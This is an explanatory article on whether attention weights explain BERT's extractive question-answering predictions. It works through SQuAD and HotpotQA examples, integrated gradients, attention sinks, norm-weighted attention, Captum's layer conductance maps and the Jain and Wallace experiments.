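# Attention Weights as Explanations of BERT Question-Answering Models

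## How BERT picks an answer, and what it means to explain the choice

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural language model that researchers at Google published in 2018. A Transformer is a network built around attention, an operation that updates each word's vector with information from the vectors for other words. BERT is commonly used for extractive question answering. The model receives a question and a passage, and marks a stretch of words in the passage as the answer, without generating new text.

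As it picks an answer, BERT computes many attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much one word draws on another. Anyone can plot them as a heat map, and a bright cell where a question word meets an answer word looks like a reason for the choice. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights do explain the model's answers.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and included some attention maps that seemed to follow the structure of sentences. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) called it a common belief that attention values make Transformers moderately interpretable, but cited research that suggested otherwise. To judge whether the belief is right, we need to be clear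 about what an attention weight is and what an explanation of an answer would have to get right.

### From a question to a span of text

The opening example in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a short passage about precipitation. One question on it is "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" The passage describes "collision with other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud", so the answer is "within a cloud".

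BERT handles this as a single sequence. A tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rarer ones split: "empower" becomes "em" and "##power" in Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for a software library that computes explanations. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT*, the pieces then go into the order [CLS], question, [SEP], passage, [SEP]. The bracketed items are special tokens that mark the start of the input and the boundaries between its parts. (They attract a surprising amount of attention, which matters for reading any heat map.)

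BERT-base, the smaller of the two published sizes, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. Each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for whether it belongs to the question or the passage. Each layer replaces the token's vector with a new one of the same length, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer has 12 attention heads that work in parallel.

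The network learns most of what it can do in pre-training, where it fills in masked words in books and Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning for question answering adds only 1,536 parameters, which form a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$ of 768 numbers each, but it also adjusts all the existing parameters. Each token $i$ has a final hidden state $T_i$. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is the token's start logit, its score for being the first token of the answer, and $E \cdot T_i$ is its end logit, its score for being the last. A softmax turns each set of logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The score of a span from token $i$ to token $j$ is $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring span with $j \geq i$.

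Here are invented logits for the end of the precipitation sentence, with every other token assumed to score far lower.

| Token | Start logit | End logit |
|---|---|---|
| ice | 3.1 | −0.4 |
| crystals | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| within | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| a | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| cloud | 2.0 | 4.6 |

"Within" has the highest start logit and "crystals" the highest end logit, for a total of 9.9, but that span would end before it began. Among valid spans, "within a cloud" has the highest total, 5.0 + 4.6 = 9.6, ahead of "ice crystals" with 3.1 + 4.9 = 8.0. So the model returns the right answer even though it gives "cloud" a lower end logit than "crystals". Explaining this choice therefore means explaining at least two logits, and perhaps also the 1.6-point margin over the runner-up.

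### The datasets and their scores

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, holds 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it in their own words and highlighted the answers in the text. Two metrics measure a model's performance, both ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one that a person gave. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If precision $P$ is the share of predicted words that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of correct words that the model predicted, then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. A model that answers "cloud" where the reference is "within a cloud" has $P = 1$ and $R = 1/2$, which gives an F1 of 2/3 and an exact match of zero. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

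Devlin and colleagues report that BERT-base reached 80.8 exact match and 88.5 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 development set. They list human scores of 82.3 and 91.2 on the separate test set. The scores are close enough to make it interesting to ask how BERT picks its answers.

High scores on SQuAD 1.1 were easier to get than they look, because every question had an answer in the paragraph. A model only had to find the span that seemed most related to the question, and earlier analyses had found that models relied on context and on matching the type of answer (a date for "when", a place for "where"). Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, addressed this with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph cannot answer but that come with a plausible wrong candidate. One asks for the name of a 1937 treaty when the text mentions such a treaty without naming it, and the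 wrong candidate is the "Bald Eagle Protection Act". On these questions a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else.

BERT indicates that a question has no answer by selecting the [CLS] token as both the start and end of the span. The no-answer score is the sum of that token's start and end logits. BERT returns a text span only if the best span's score exceeds the no-answer score by more than a threshold $\tau$, tuned on the development set. If [CLS] had a start logit of 4.0 and an end logit of 4.5 in the example above, the no-answer score would be 8.5, and BERT would return "within a cloud" for any threshold below 1.1.

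Most questions in both versions of SQuAD can be answered from one sentence. HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has questions that span two Wikipedia paragraphs. One of its 112,779 examples asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". One paragraph identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and the other links Wood to the answer, the band Malfunkshun. In the "distractor" version of the task, the model gets the two relevant paragraphs shuffled among eight irrelevant ones. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so van Aken and colleagues had to cut down the distracting text. The dataset is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026), a paper on question answering with knowledge graphs and large language models, tests on 500 HotpotQA questions.

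HotpotQA's crowdworkers also recorded the supporting facts, meaning the sentences they needed for the answer, and a system can be scored on how well it identifies them. A joint score multiplies the precision on the answer by the precision on the supporting facts, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the products. The baseline model of Yang and colleagues, which predates BERT, got 58.3 F1 on answers and 66.7 on supporting facts in the distractor setting, but only 40.9 on the joint score. Yang and colleagues treat supporting-fact scores as a measure of explainability, which is generous, because the labels record which sentences people relied on, and a model can learn to identify those sentences while getting the answer some other way.

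### What one attention weight is

Within one head, every token's current vector yields three shorter vectors through learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. In BERT-base each has 768 / 12 = 64 numbers. Stack the queries of all tokens into a matrix $Q$, the keys into $K$ and the values into $V$, and the head computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

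where $d_k$ is the length of a key, here 64. Take the token "within". The head forms the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the input, "within" included, and divides each result by 8. The softmax turns these into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for "within" is then the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Do this for every token and the weights form the attention matrix, with one row per attending token.

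An attention weight sets how much of a token's value vector is mixed in, so the token's contribution also depends on the size of that vector. Suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 4). Their contributions are (0.08, 0) and (0, 0.8), so the second is ten times as large even though its weight is a quarter of the first's.

After the 12 heads apply their attention weights, the layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which can amplify one head's contribution or shrink it to almost nothing. The layer then adds back the token's previous hidden state through a residual connection, which bypasses the heads. After a rescaling, a feed-forward layer expands each vector to 3,072 numbers and compresses it back to 768, with another residual connection around this step. The next layer repeats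 the process with new queries, keys and values, so an attention weight in layer 3 has nine more layers between it and the logits.

An attention weight applies to the vector at a token's position, and that vector represents a single token only in the first layer. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that a weight describes one point in the computation, and that the representations it applies to may already contain information from other inputs. A high weight on "cloud" in layer 8 applies to the vector at that position, which by then may hold information from much of the sentence.

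Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had made a similar complaint about recurrent networks with attention in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). An input can influence the output of such a network through its memory as well as through attention, so attention alone doesn't fully explain the output. BERT has no recurrent memory, but its residual connections raise the same problem.

Attention is still important to BERT. When Devlin and colleagues trained a version in which each token could attend only to tokens on its left, F1 on SQuAD fell from 87.9 to 77.8. But that result measures the effect of the mechanism over thousands of questions, and doesn't show what an individual weight reveals about a particular answer.

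Another mismatch is that the attention formula has no term for any output. Training has shaped the heads to be useful for finding answers, but when BERT processes a new question, it computes its attention weights without reference to the particular logit being explained. At 384 tokens, the input length van Aken and colleagues used for SQuAD, BERT-base produces 144 attention matrices containing about 21 million weights in total. The same weights would have to explain why the answer starts at "within", why it ends at "cloud", and why the model did not choose "ice crystals".

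The start logit of "within" depends only on that token's final hidden state, so in the last layer only that token's row of each attention matrix can affect the logit. In earlier layers, every row can affect it. The forward pass does not determine which heads, layers and rows to look at, so anyone who explains a prediction with attention has to choose them.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

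An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to understand or repair a model needs faithfulness above all, since the model may not work the way people expect.

Even in ordinary cases, an explanation can convince readers without being faithful to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a small network to sort questions by the type of answer they need. It correctly classed "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?" as a yes/no question. Most people would explain this by pointing to the opening "did". Their attribution method also picked out "charles" as a trigger for the yes/no class, a correlation they call undesirable. An explanation that highlighted only "did" would satisfy nearly every reader and hide this defect.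 One that highlighted "charles" would look wrong, but it would be more faithful if the attribution is correct.

The "if" is necessary because the evidence about "charles" comes from an attribution method, which can be wrong. The obvious check is to replace "charles" with another first name, creating a changed input called a counterfactual, and see whether the prediction changes.

The same confusion can arise with SQuAD. Suppose an attention head gives a large weight to "cloud" in the row for "Where". This is equally consistent with a model that identifies where the collisions happen and one that picks the nearest phrase that could be a place. A reader who already knows the right answer will tend to assume the first.

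### Ablation and integrated gradients

Testing whether an attention map is faithful requires an independent measure of what the model depends on. Much of the evidence relies on two such measures, ablation and integrated gradients, and both are open to criticism.

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of the model or the input and measuring how the output changes. A simple measure of the ablation effect of an input word $i$ on a chosen output $f$ is the difference $f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ set to zero})$. If setting "collide" to zero lowers the start logit of "within" from 5.0 to 3.5, then "collide" has an ablation effect of 1.5 on that logit. The same procedure works on an attention head or a hidden state.

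Removing a word is an appealing test because the experimenter changes the input and observes the effect. But the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Bastings and Filippova warn that a drop in probability can therefore have more to do with the unusual input than with the missing word.

Parts of a model that can substitute for each other cause a different problem. The 2016 SQuAD paper has an example in its logistic regression baseline. Removing the word-pair features alone lowered F1 on the development set from 51.0 to 45.4, removing the grammatical-path features alone lowered it to 46.4, and removing both lowered it to 35.8. The joint loss of 15.2 points is larger than the sum of the separate losses, 10.2, so each group partly compensated for the loss of the other. A small effect from removing one part therefore cannot show that the part is unused.

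Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, an attribution method that assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to one chosen output. The plain gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in an input, fails to measure this where a function has levelled off. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0.

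Their remedy is to add up gradients along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero word vectors. Captum replaces every word with a padding token and keeps [CLS] and [SEP]. BERT represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, so a token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. In practice, programs approximate the integral with an average over 20 to 300 steps.

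If $F(a,b) = ab$, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), then the path from the baseline to the input is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, which equals $3\alpha$ along the path and averages 3/2. Multiplying this average by the change in $a$, which is 2, gives $a$ an attribution of 3. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $a$, which equals $2\alpha$ along the path and averages 1. Multiplying by the change in $b$, which is 3, gives $b$ an attribution of 3 as well. The attributions sum to 6, which equals $F(2,3) - F(0,0)$.

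That equality always holds and is called completeness. The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The effects of ablation need not add up this way. In the same example, setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 6, and so does setting $b$ to zero, so the two effects sum to 12 for a function whose value is 6. Attention weights sum to 1 in every row, whatever the logits are.

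Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. If the baseline in the example moves to (1, 1), the attributions become 2 for $a$ and 3 for $b$. The attributions also depend on the path. For the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a method that averages over several paths gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". Some theorems identify integrated gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, points out that each theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

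Two separate scores of 3 also fail to show that neither input in the product $ab$ has any effect without the other. This is a serious gap in question answering, where a word in the passage usually matters because of a word in the question, so some researchers attribute answers to pairs of words.

Unlike attention, integrated gradients has a target, an output that the user must name before the calculation can start. Captum runs it twice on one question, once for the start logit and once for the end logit, and gets two different patterns of important words.

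### Three claims that an attention map can support

People who present an attention map as an explanation may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The most modest claim is that an attention weight describes how information is mixed. For a given head and input, it is the proportion in which the output at one position draws on the value vector at another. This is true by definition of the attention formula. But a large weight does not establish that the original word had much influence, since the value vector may be tiny, the output matrix may suppress it, and the position may no longer represent that word.

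A stronger claim is that a weight measures how important a token is to the answer. This could easily be false, but it can be tested. If it is true, deleting highly weighted tokens should change the start and end logits more than deleting other tokens, and substituting a very different set of weights should change the answer. The claim can also be partly true, or true only for some ways of combining heads and layers, so a single failed test does not refute it.

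The most ambitious claim is that the weights show the model's reasoning. Even a perfect ranking of tokens by importance would not do that, because a ranking has no steps. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge this limit in the methods they favour over attention, writing that one score per token is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". In the Malfunkshun question, the model is meant to get from the album "Apple" to Andrew Wood, and from Wood to his earlier band. But the paragraph on Malfunkshun introduces Wood as "later of Mother Love Bone", so a model could match that phrase to the question and take the other band in the paragraph, without using the album. Either way, it would put weight on "Wood", "Mother Love Bone" and "Malfunkshun". To tell which route it took, one would have to change the fact about the album and see whether the answer changes.

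## An attention map of one SQuAD question, compared with attribution

The tutorial for the attribution library Captum uses an example short enough that its attention map can be inspected cell by cell. The question is "What is important to us?" and the passage is one sentence, "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." A BERT-base model fine-tuned on SQuAD correctly answers "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds", with a start probability of 0.72 for "to" and an end probability of 0.73 for "kinds".

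The input has 26 tokens, including the special tokens, so each of the 144 attention matrices has 676 cells. The word "to" occurs three times, and the answer starts at the third, which is token 13 if [CLS] is token 0.

### The raw maps

The second part of the Captum tutorial plots the attention matrices of the 12 heads in the last layer. The maps have bright diagonals and a bright vertical stripe at [SEP], so tokens throughout the input put much of their attention weight on a separator with no content of its own. A summary plot with one map per layer has the same diagonals, with stripes at both [SEP] and [CLS].

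The summary plot merges 12 heads by taking the square root of the sum of their squared weights in each cell. This favours heads with concentrated weights. A cell that gets 0.9 from one head and nothing from the other eleven has a merged value of 0.9, while a cell that gets 0.075 from each of the twelve has the same total but a merged value of only 0.26. The plot therefore exaggerates the stripes somewhat, although they are also clearly visible in the single-head maps.

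The diagonals are easy to misread. A cell on the main diagonal is a token attending to itself, and a cell next to that diagonal is a token attending to its neighbour. But in this example, a head that matched identical words would also produce a short diagonal, because "is important to us" appears in the question and again seven tokens later in the passage.

Captum concludes that raw attention weights are not a trustworthy measure of how tokens relate. These maps do not show why the answer starts at "to".

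### Why [SEP] draws so much attention

Similar stripes appear in other text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran pre-trained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. Over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, a segment's two [SEP] tokens would together get about 1/64 of it. Early heads attended heavily to [CLS], and the deepest ones to full stops and commas.

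Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, with 86.8% accuracy against human grammatical labels, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubted another explanation, that [SEP] gathers a summary of its segment for other heads to use. If it did, the row for [SEP] itself should spread over the whole segment, but they found that [SEP] tokens put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

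They also computed how fast the pre-training loss changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small, so slightly changing that attention hardly affected the model's predictions. This supports the no-op account, but a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and the loss measured how well BERT filled in masked words, not how well it answered questions.

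In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied models fine-tuned on seven tasks, including one built from SQuAD. They labelled about 400 attention maps by hand as vertical, diagonal, a mix of the two, block-shaped or irregular, and trained an image classifier to sort more. Only the irregular maps seemed likely to carry linguistic information beyond adjacency and separators, and these made up 32% to 61% of the total, depending on the task. Nearly all the vertical stripes marked [CLS], mostly in earlier layers, or [SEP], mostly in later ones, although Kovaleva and colleagues had expected some to mark nouns, verbs or negations.

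An attention pattern can be easy to interpret without affecting the model's accuracy. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that linked words in the same semantic frame, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Replacing either head's attention weights with uniform ones did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks they tested.

Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, a head can't give every token zero weight. But it can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The weighted sum is then also close to zero, and the residual connection carries the old hidden state forward almost unchanged. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) observed this in BERT-base after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One head put almost all its weight on [SEP] and punctuation tokens, whose value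 vectors were small.

Squeezing the other weights to almost zero requires extreme inputs to the softmax, which require huge activations earlier in the network. Bondarenko and colleagues then stretched the softmax output slightly and clipped it, so that a weight could be exactly zero without extreme inputs. When they pre-trained BERT this way, the largest activations fell from about 735 to about 20 at the best setting, and the model predicted masked words slightly better than before. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the huge activations nearly disappeared when attention heads had an easier way to add almost nothing to a token's representation.

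Researchers now call tokens like [SEP] attention sinks, a name that became common after Xiao and colleagues described the pattern in text-generating models in 2023. In those models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the first token as a place to "soak up" unneeded attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention, and 83% in one layer.

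*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, treats BERT's [SEP] and [CLS] as early cases of attention sinks. BERT lets every token attend in both directions, so its sinks need not be at the start of the input. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which also attend in both directions, sinks move from one position to another during generation, and whichever token is the sink has the smallest norm in value space.

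A model can depend on a sink that contributes almost nothing to its output. For example, language models that process long streams of text break down if the first tokens are dropped from memory. The softmax helps explain this because it makes the attention weights sum to one. If a head puts 0.9 on the sink and shares 0.1 among all other tokens, deleting the sink multiplies every other weight by ten, and a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a large vector. So if deleting [SEP] changed the answer, that would not show that [SEP] had supplied information.

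There are other explanations of sinks besides the no-op account, at least for larger models. Su and colleagues describe work that treats sinks as an implicit bias, a roughly constant vector that the network needs and adds through attention. According to an analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that combine images and text carries structured, global information that affects the output. Some designers have stopped relying on sinks. Su and colleagues report that GPT-OSS has a learned bias that absorbs surplus attention, and that Qwen3-Next has gates that can shut off a head's output. For [SEP] in BERT, the no-op account is the most convincing because the value vectors and gradients are small.

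It is better to keep the [SEP] column in the map and measure how much each token actually adds than to delete the column and rescale each row. Rescaling can make an almost inactive head look as if it makes a strong connection. For example, a row with 0.95 on [SEP], 0.04 on "important" and 0.01 on "us" would become 0.8 on "important" and 0.2 on "us".

### Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector

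Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed such a measure. They rewrote the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. The vector $f(x_j)$ is what token $j$ would add at full weight. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the contribution by its length, or norm, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, which equals the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$.

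Here is an invented row for the "to" that starts the answer, with the remaining 0.05 of the weight spread over other tokens.

| Attended token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| important | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

The attention map would show a bright cell at [SEP] and a faint one at "important", although "important" adds almost four times as much.

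Real heads vary about as much as this. The length of $f(x)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head that Kobayashi and colleagues found in pre-trained BERT. When they recomputed the maps for the Wikipedia text that Clark and colleagues had used, the contributions of [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation were generally small. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], so [SEP] tokens with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors. For ordinary words it was −0.06. Length also distinguished common words from rare ones better than weight did, with a correlation with frequency rank of 0.75, compared with 0.06 for weight.

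Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a German-to-English translation model, using human annotations of which words correspond. Picking the source word with the largest contribution instead of the largest weight cut the alignment error in the best layer from 29.8 to 25.0. This score measures agreement with human alignments, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. They left fine-tuned BERT to future work.

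Multiplying by length corrects only one of several errors. It ignores direction, which affects the start logit because the logit is a dot product with the start vector $S$. For example, suppose $S$ points along the first of two axes and we ignore everything after the attention step. If [SEP] contributes (0.08, 0) and "important" contributes (0, 0.30), "important" has the larger norm, but only [SEP] changes the start logit.

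Contributions can also cancel. Two tokens that add (0.30, 0) and (−0.30, 0) each get a score of 0.30, though together they add nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues' version for whole layers sums each token's vectors across all heads before taking the length. This accounts for cancellation between heads but not between tokens. Later layers may also amplify or remove a contribution.

Like the raw weight, the norm is the same whether we are explaining the prediction for the start of the answer or the end. Captum's tutorial uses attribution to overcome this limitation.

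### Layer conductance

Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a neutral baseline to the real input, scores the words of the input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to quantities inside the network. The conductance of an internal quantity $y$ is the part of the input's attribution that flows through $y$. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the definition simplifies to

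$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{d y}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ now measures progress from the baseline (0) to the real input (1). At each small step, a program multiplies the effect of $y$ on the output by the change in $y$, and adds up the results. Layer conductance applies this to everything a layer puts out. Captum's *Layer Attribution* describes the result as the total conductance of each neuron in the layer's output.

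Let $y$ be an attention weight that rises from 0.1 at the baseline to 0.3 halfway and 0.4 at the real input. If the output's gradient with respect to $y$ is 5 in the first half and 1 in the second, the conductance is 5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1. A weight that stays at 0.9 throughout has a conductance of zero. Unlike a norm, conductance has a sign and refers to a particular output.

The conductances of a complete layer add up to the change in the output between baseline and input. This isn't guaranteed for the attention weights alone, because information also reaches the output through the value vectors and the residual connection.

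Most evidence on how well conductance predicts the effect of ablation comes from image models. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time for 100 photographs and found a correlation of 0.79 between conductance and the drop in the model's score. A simpler measure, gradient times activation, reached 0.92, although they argue that removing filters one at a time artificially favours it. On a network that reads handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found conductance predicted the effect of removing neurons about as well as gradient times change, while another method, DeepLIFT, had a much smaller error in one of the two layers tested. So conductance has some support as a measure of importance, but neither study applied it to attention weights.

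For the SQuAD example, Captum uses its usual baseline, which replaces every token except [CLS] and [SEP] with padding. In the second part of the tutorial, the baseline also keeps the original positions and the division into question and passage. Captum first computes a score for each token's hidden state at each layer. For the start logit, the score of "what" rises from layer 1 to layer 10 and then declines, while the "to" that starts the answer scores highest in the last two layers. For the end logit, "kinds" has a positive score in every layer, with the highest scores in the last two.

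The two parts of Captum's tutorial disagree about some of the rest. The first part singles out "em", the first piece of "empower", as remarkably high in the last three layers, while the second singles out "important" in layers 5 and 6. This may be because the baselines differ, since the first part also sets every token's position to zero and assigns the whole input to the question's segment. The models may also differ, because the reader has to supply a fine-tuned copy.

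### Which links the attribution maps pick out

Captum then computes the conductance of every attention weight. In the resulting maps, the diagonals and the [SEP] stripe disappear, leaving a few isolated links between words. In the last layer, four heads connect "what" with "it" for the start logit, and another connects "important" with "to". For the end logit, attribution shifts towards "kinds", which one head connects with "humans". When the heads are merged, the start-logit maps for layers 4, 7, 10 and 11 emphasise the links between "it" and "is" and between "important" and "to". Captum's documentation describes these scores as "more meaningful" than attention weights or vector norms.

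In layer 12, the last layer, the only attention weights that can affect the start logit of "to" are those in the row where "to" is the attending token. The same holds for "kinds" and the end logit. We can therefore check, without running anything, some of the weights that look more like reasons.

| Logit | Heads in layer 12 | Link reported by Captum | Can it affect the logit of the chosen token? |
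|---|---|---|---|
| Start ("to") | 2, 4, 9, 12 | what–it | No |
| Start ("to") | 10, 11 | it–it | No |
| Start ("to") | 8 | important–to | Only if "to" is attending |
| Start ("to") | 1 | to–what | Only if "to" is attending |
| End ("kinds") | 11 | humans–kinds | Only if "kinds" is attending |
| End ("kinds") | 5, 6, 8 | it–em, it–##power, it–and | No |
| End ("kinds") | the first few, 10 | it–what | No |

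So for most of the heads on this list, attribution highlights links that can't have influenced the logit of the chosen token. These links probably appear because the tutorial's code computes attributions for the highest start logit in the sequence, whichever token it belongs to, instead of for the logit of token 13. The two are the same at the real input. Near the baseline, where almost every word is padding, another token may have the highest logit, and its row then receives the gradients. A bright cell for "what" and "it" in layer 12 therefore means that one of those two tokens had the highest start logit at some point between the baseline and the real input. Fixing the target to token 13 would remove these cells.

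The [SEP] stripe could be missing because of the baseline. Conductance counts only changes from the baseline, which contains both [SEP] tokens. If a head puts 0.9 on [SEP] for the padded baseline, the real text and every point between, that weight scores zero even if the output is very sensitive to it. The small gradients that Clark and colleagues measured suggest that the output is not very sensitive, so a low score is probably right. But the clean map doesn't confirm this, because a weight that never changes would be missing from it either way.

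Merging the heads adds another distortion because Captum again squares the values, which removes their signs. If one head's weight raises the start logit by 0.5 and another's lowers it by 0.5, the merged cell shows 0.71, which a reader would mistake for strong support.

These faults could be fixed, and the corrected maps might well be better than raw attention, but the tutorial can't establish that because it judges a single short example by eye. It doesn't remove the links with high conductance to see whether the logits fall, or compare the effect with that of removing an equal number of links chosen by attention weight or norm. A reader who finds the link between "important" and "to" convincing already knows that the answer comes after "important to us". The comparison shows that the attribution maps are more plausible than the raw ones, but not whether they are more faithful.

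The example is also too easy to show whether a model understands the question or only matches words. The passage repeats "is important to us" from the question, and the answer comes right after it. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads, in models trained to compare sentences, that gave high weights to words appearing in both sentences. A model with such heads could find this answer by locating the repeated phrase and starting at the next word, so a link between "important" and "to" is as consistent with word matching as with comprehension. Adding a sentence such as "What is important to us is often hard to say" to the passage would create a second match for the phrase and might change the model's answer.

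## Changing the attention weights: the dispute over attention as explanation

If an attention map shows why a model gave an answer, a very different map should lead to a different answer. In 2019 several groups tested this by overwriting attention weights, mostly in models simpler than BERT. The groups disagreed about what the results meant.

### One row of weights over a news story

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. For question answering, the model condenses the question into one query vector. An attention layer compares the query with every hidden state $h_t$ in the passage to compute a weight $\alpha_t$. The final layer predicts the answer from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The model therefore produces a single row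 of weights for each question, right before the output, whereas BERT-base produces 144 attention matrices to choose from.

They took questions from two datasets. CNN has fill-in-the-blank questions about news articles, with names replaced by codes such as "entity13". bAbI has very simple stories with a 40-word vocabulary, and its three tasks require one, two or three supporting facts. In both datasets, the model predicts a word or entity instead of marking a span, so the tasks are similar but not identical to extractive question answering. The recurrent model correctly answered 64% of the CNN questions, and 100%, 48% and 62% of the questions in the three bAbI tasks.

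In their first experiment, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. These were leave-one-out, which is the change in the prediction when the word is removed, and a gradient computed with the attention weights held fixed. They measured attention's agreement with each using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

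| Dataset | Average length in words | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, encoder without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.20 means that the two measures rank 60% of word pairs in the same order and 40% in opposite orders. The correlation with gradients was around 0.4 on most of the other tasks, such as classifying film reviews, so question answering had one of the lowest correlations.

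The last column is for an encoder that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the lower correlations, because each of its hidden states may contain information from the whole text, while the heat map assigns that state's weight to one word. The much higher correlations in the last column support this. However, the encoder that processes words separately was markedly worse at answering questions, so few people would want to use the model that produced these correlations.

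Kendall's τ is also a harsh measure for a long article, because most of the 761 words are irrelevant to the answer and their order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out scores, which were subject to the same noise, generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. They couldn't rule out that attention correctly identifies the top few words, which are the ones people look at in a heat map.

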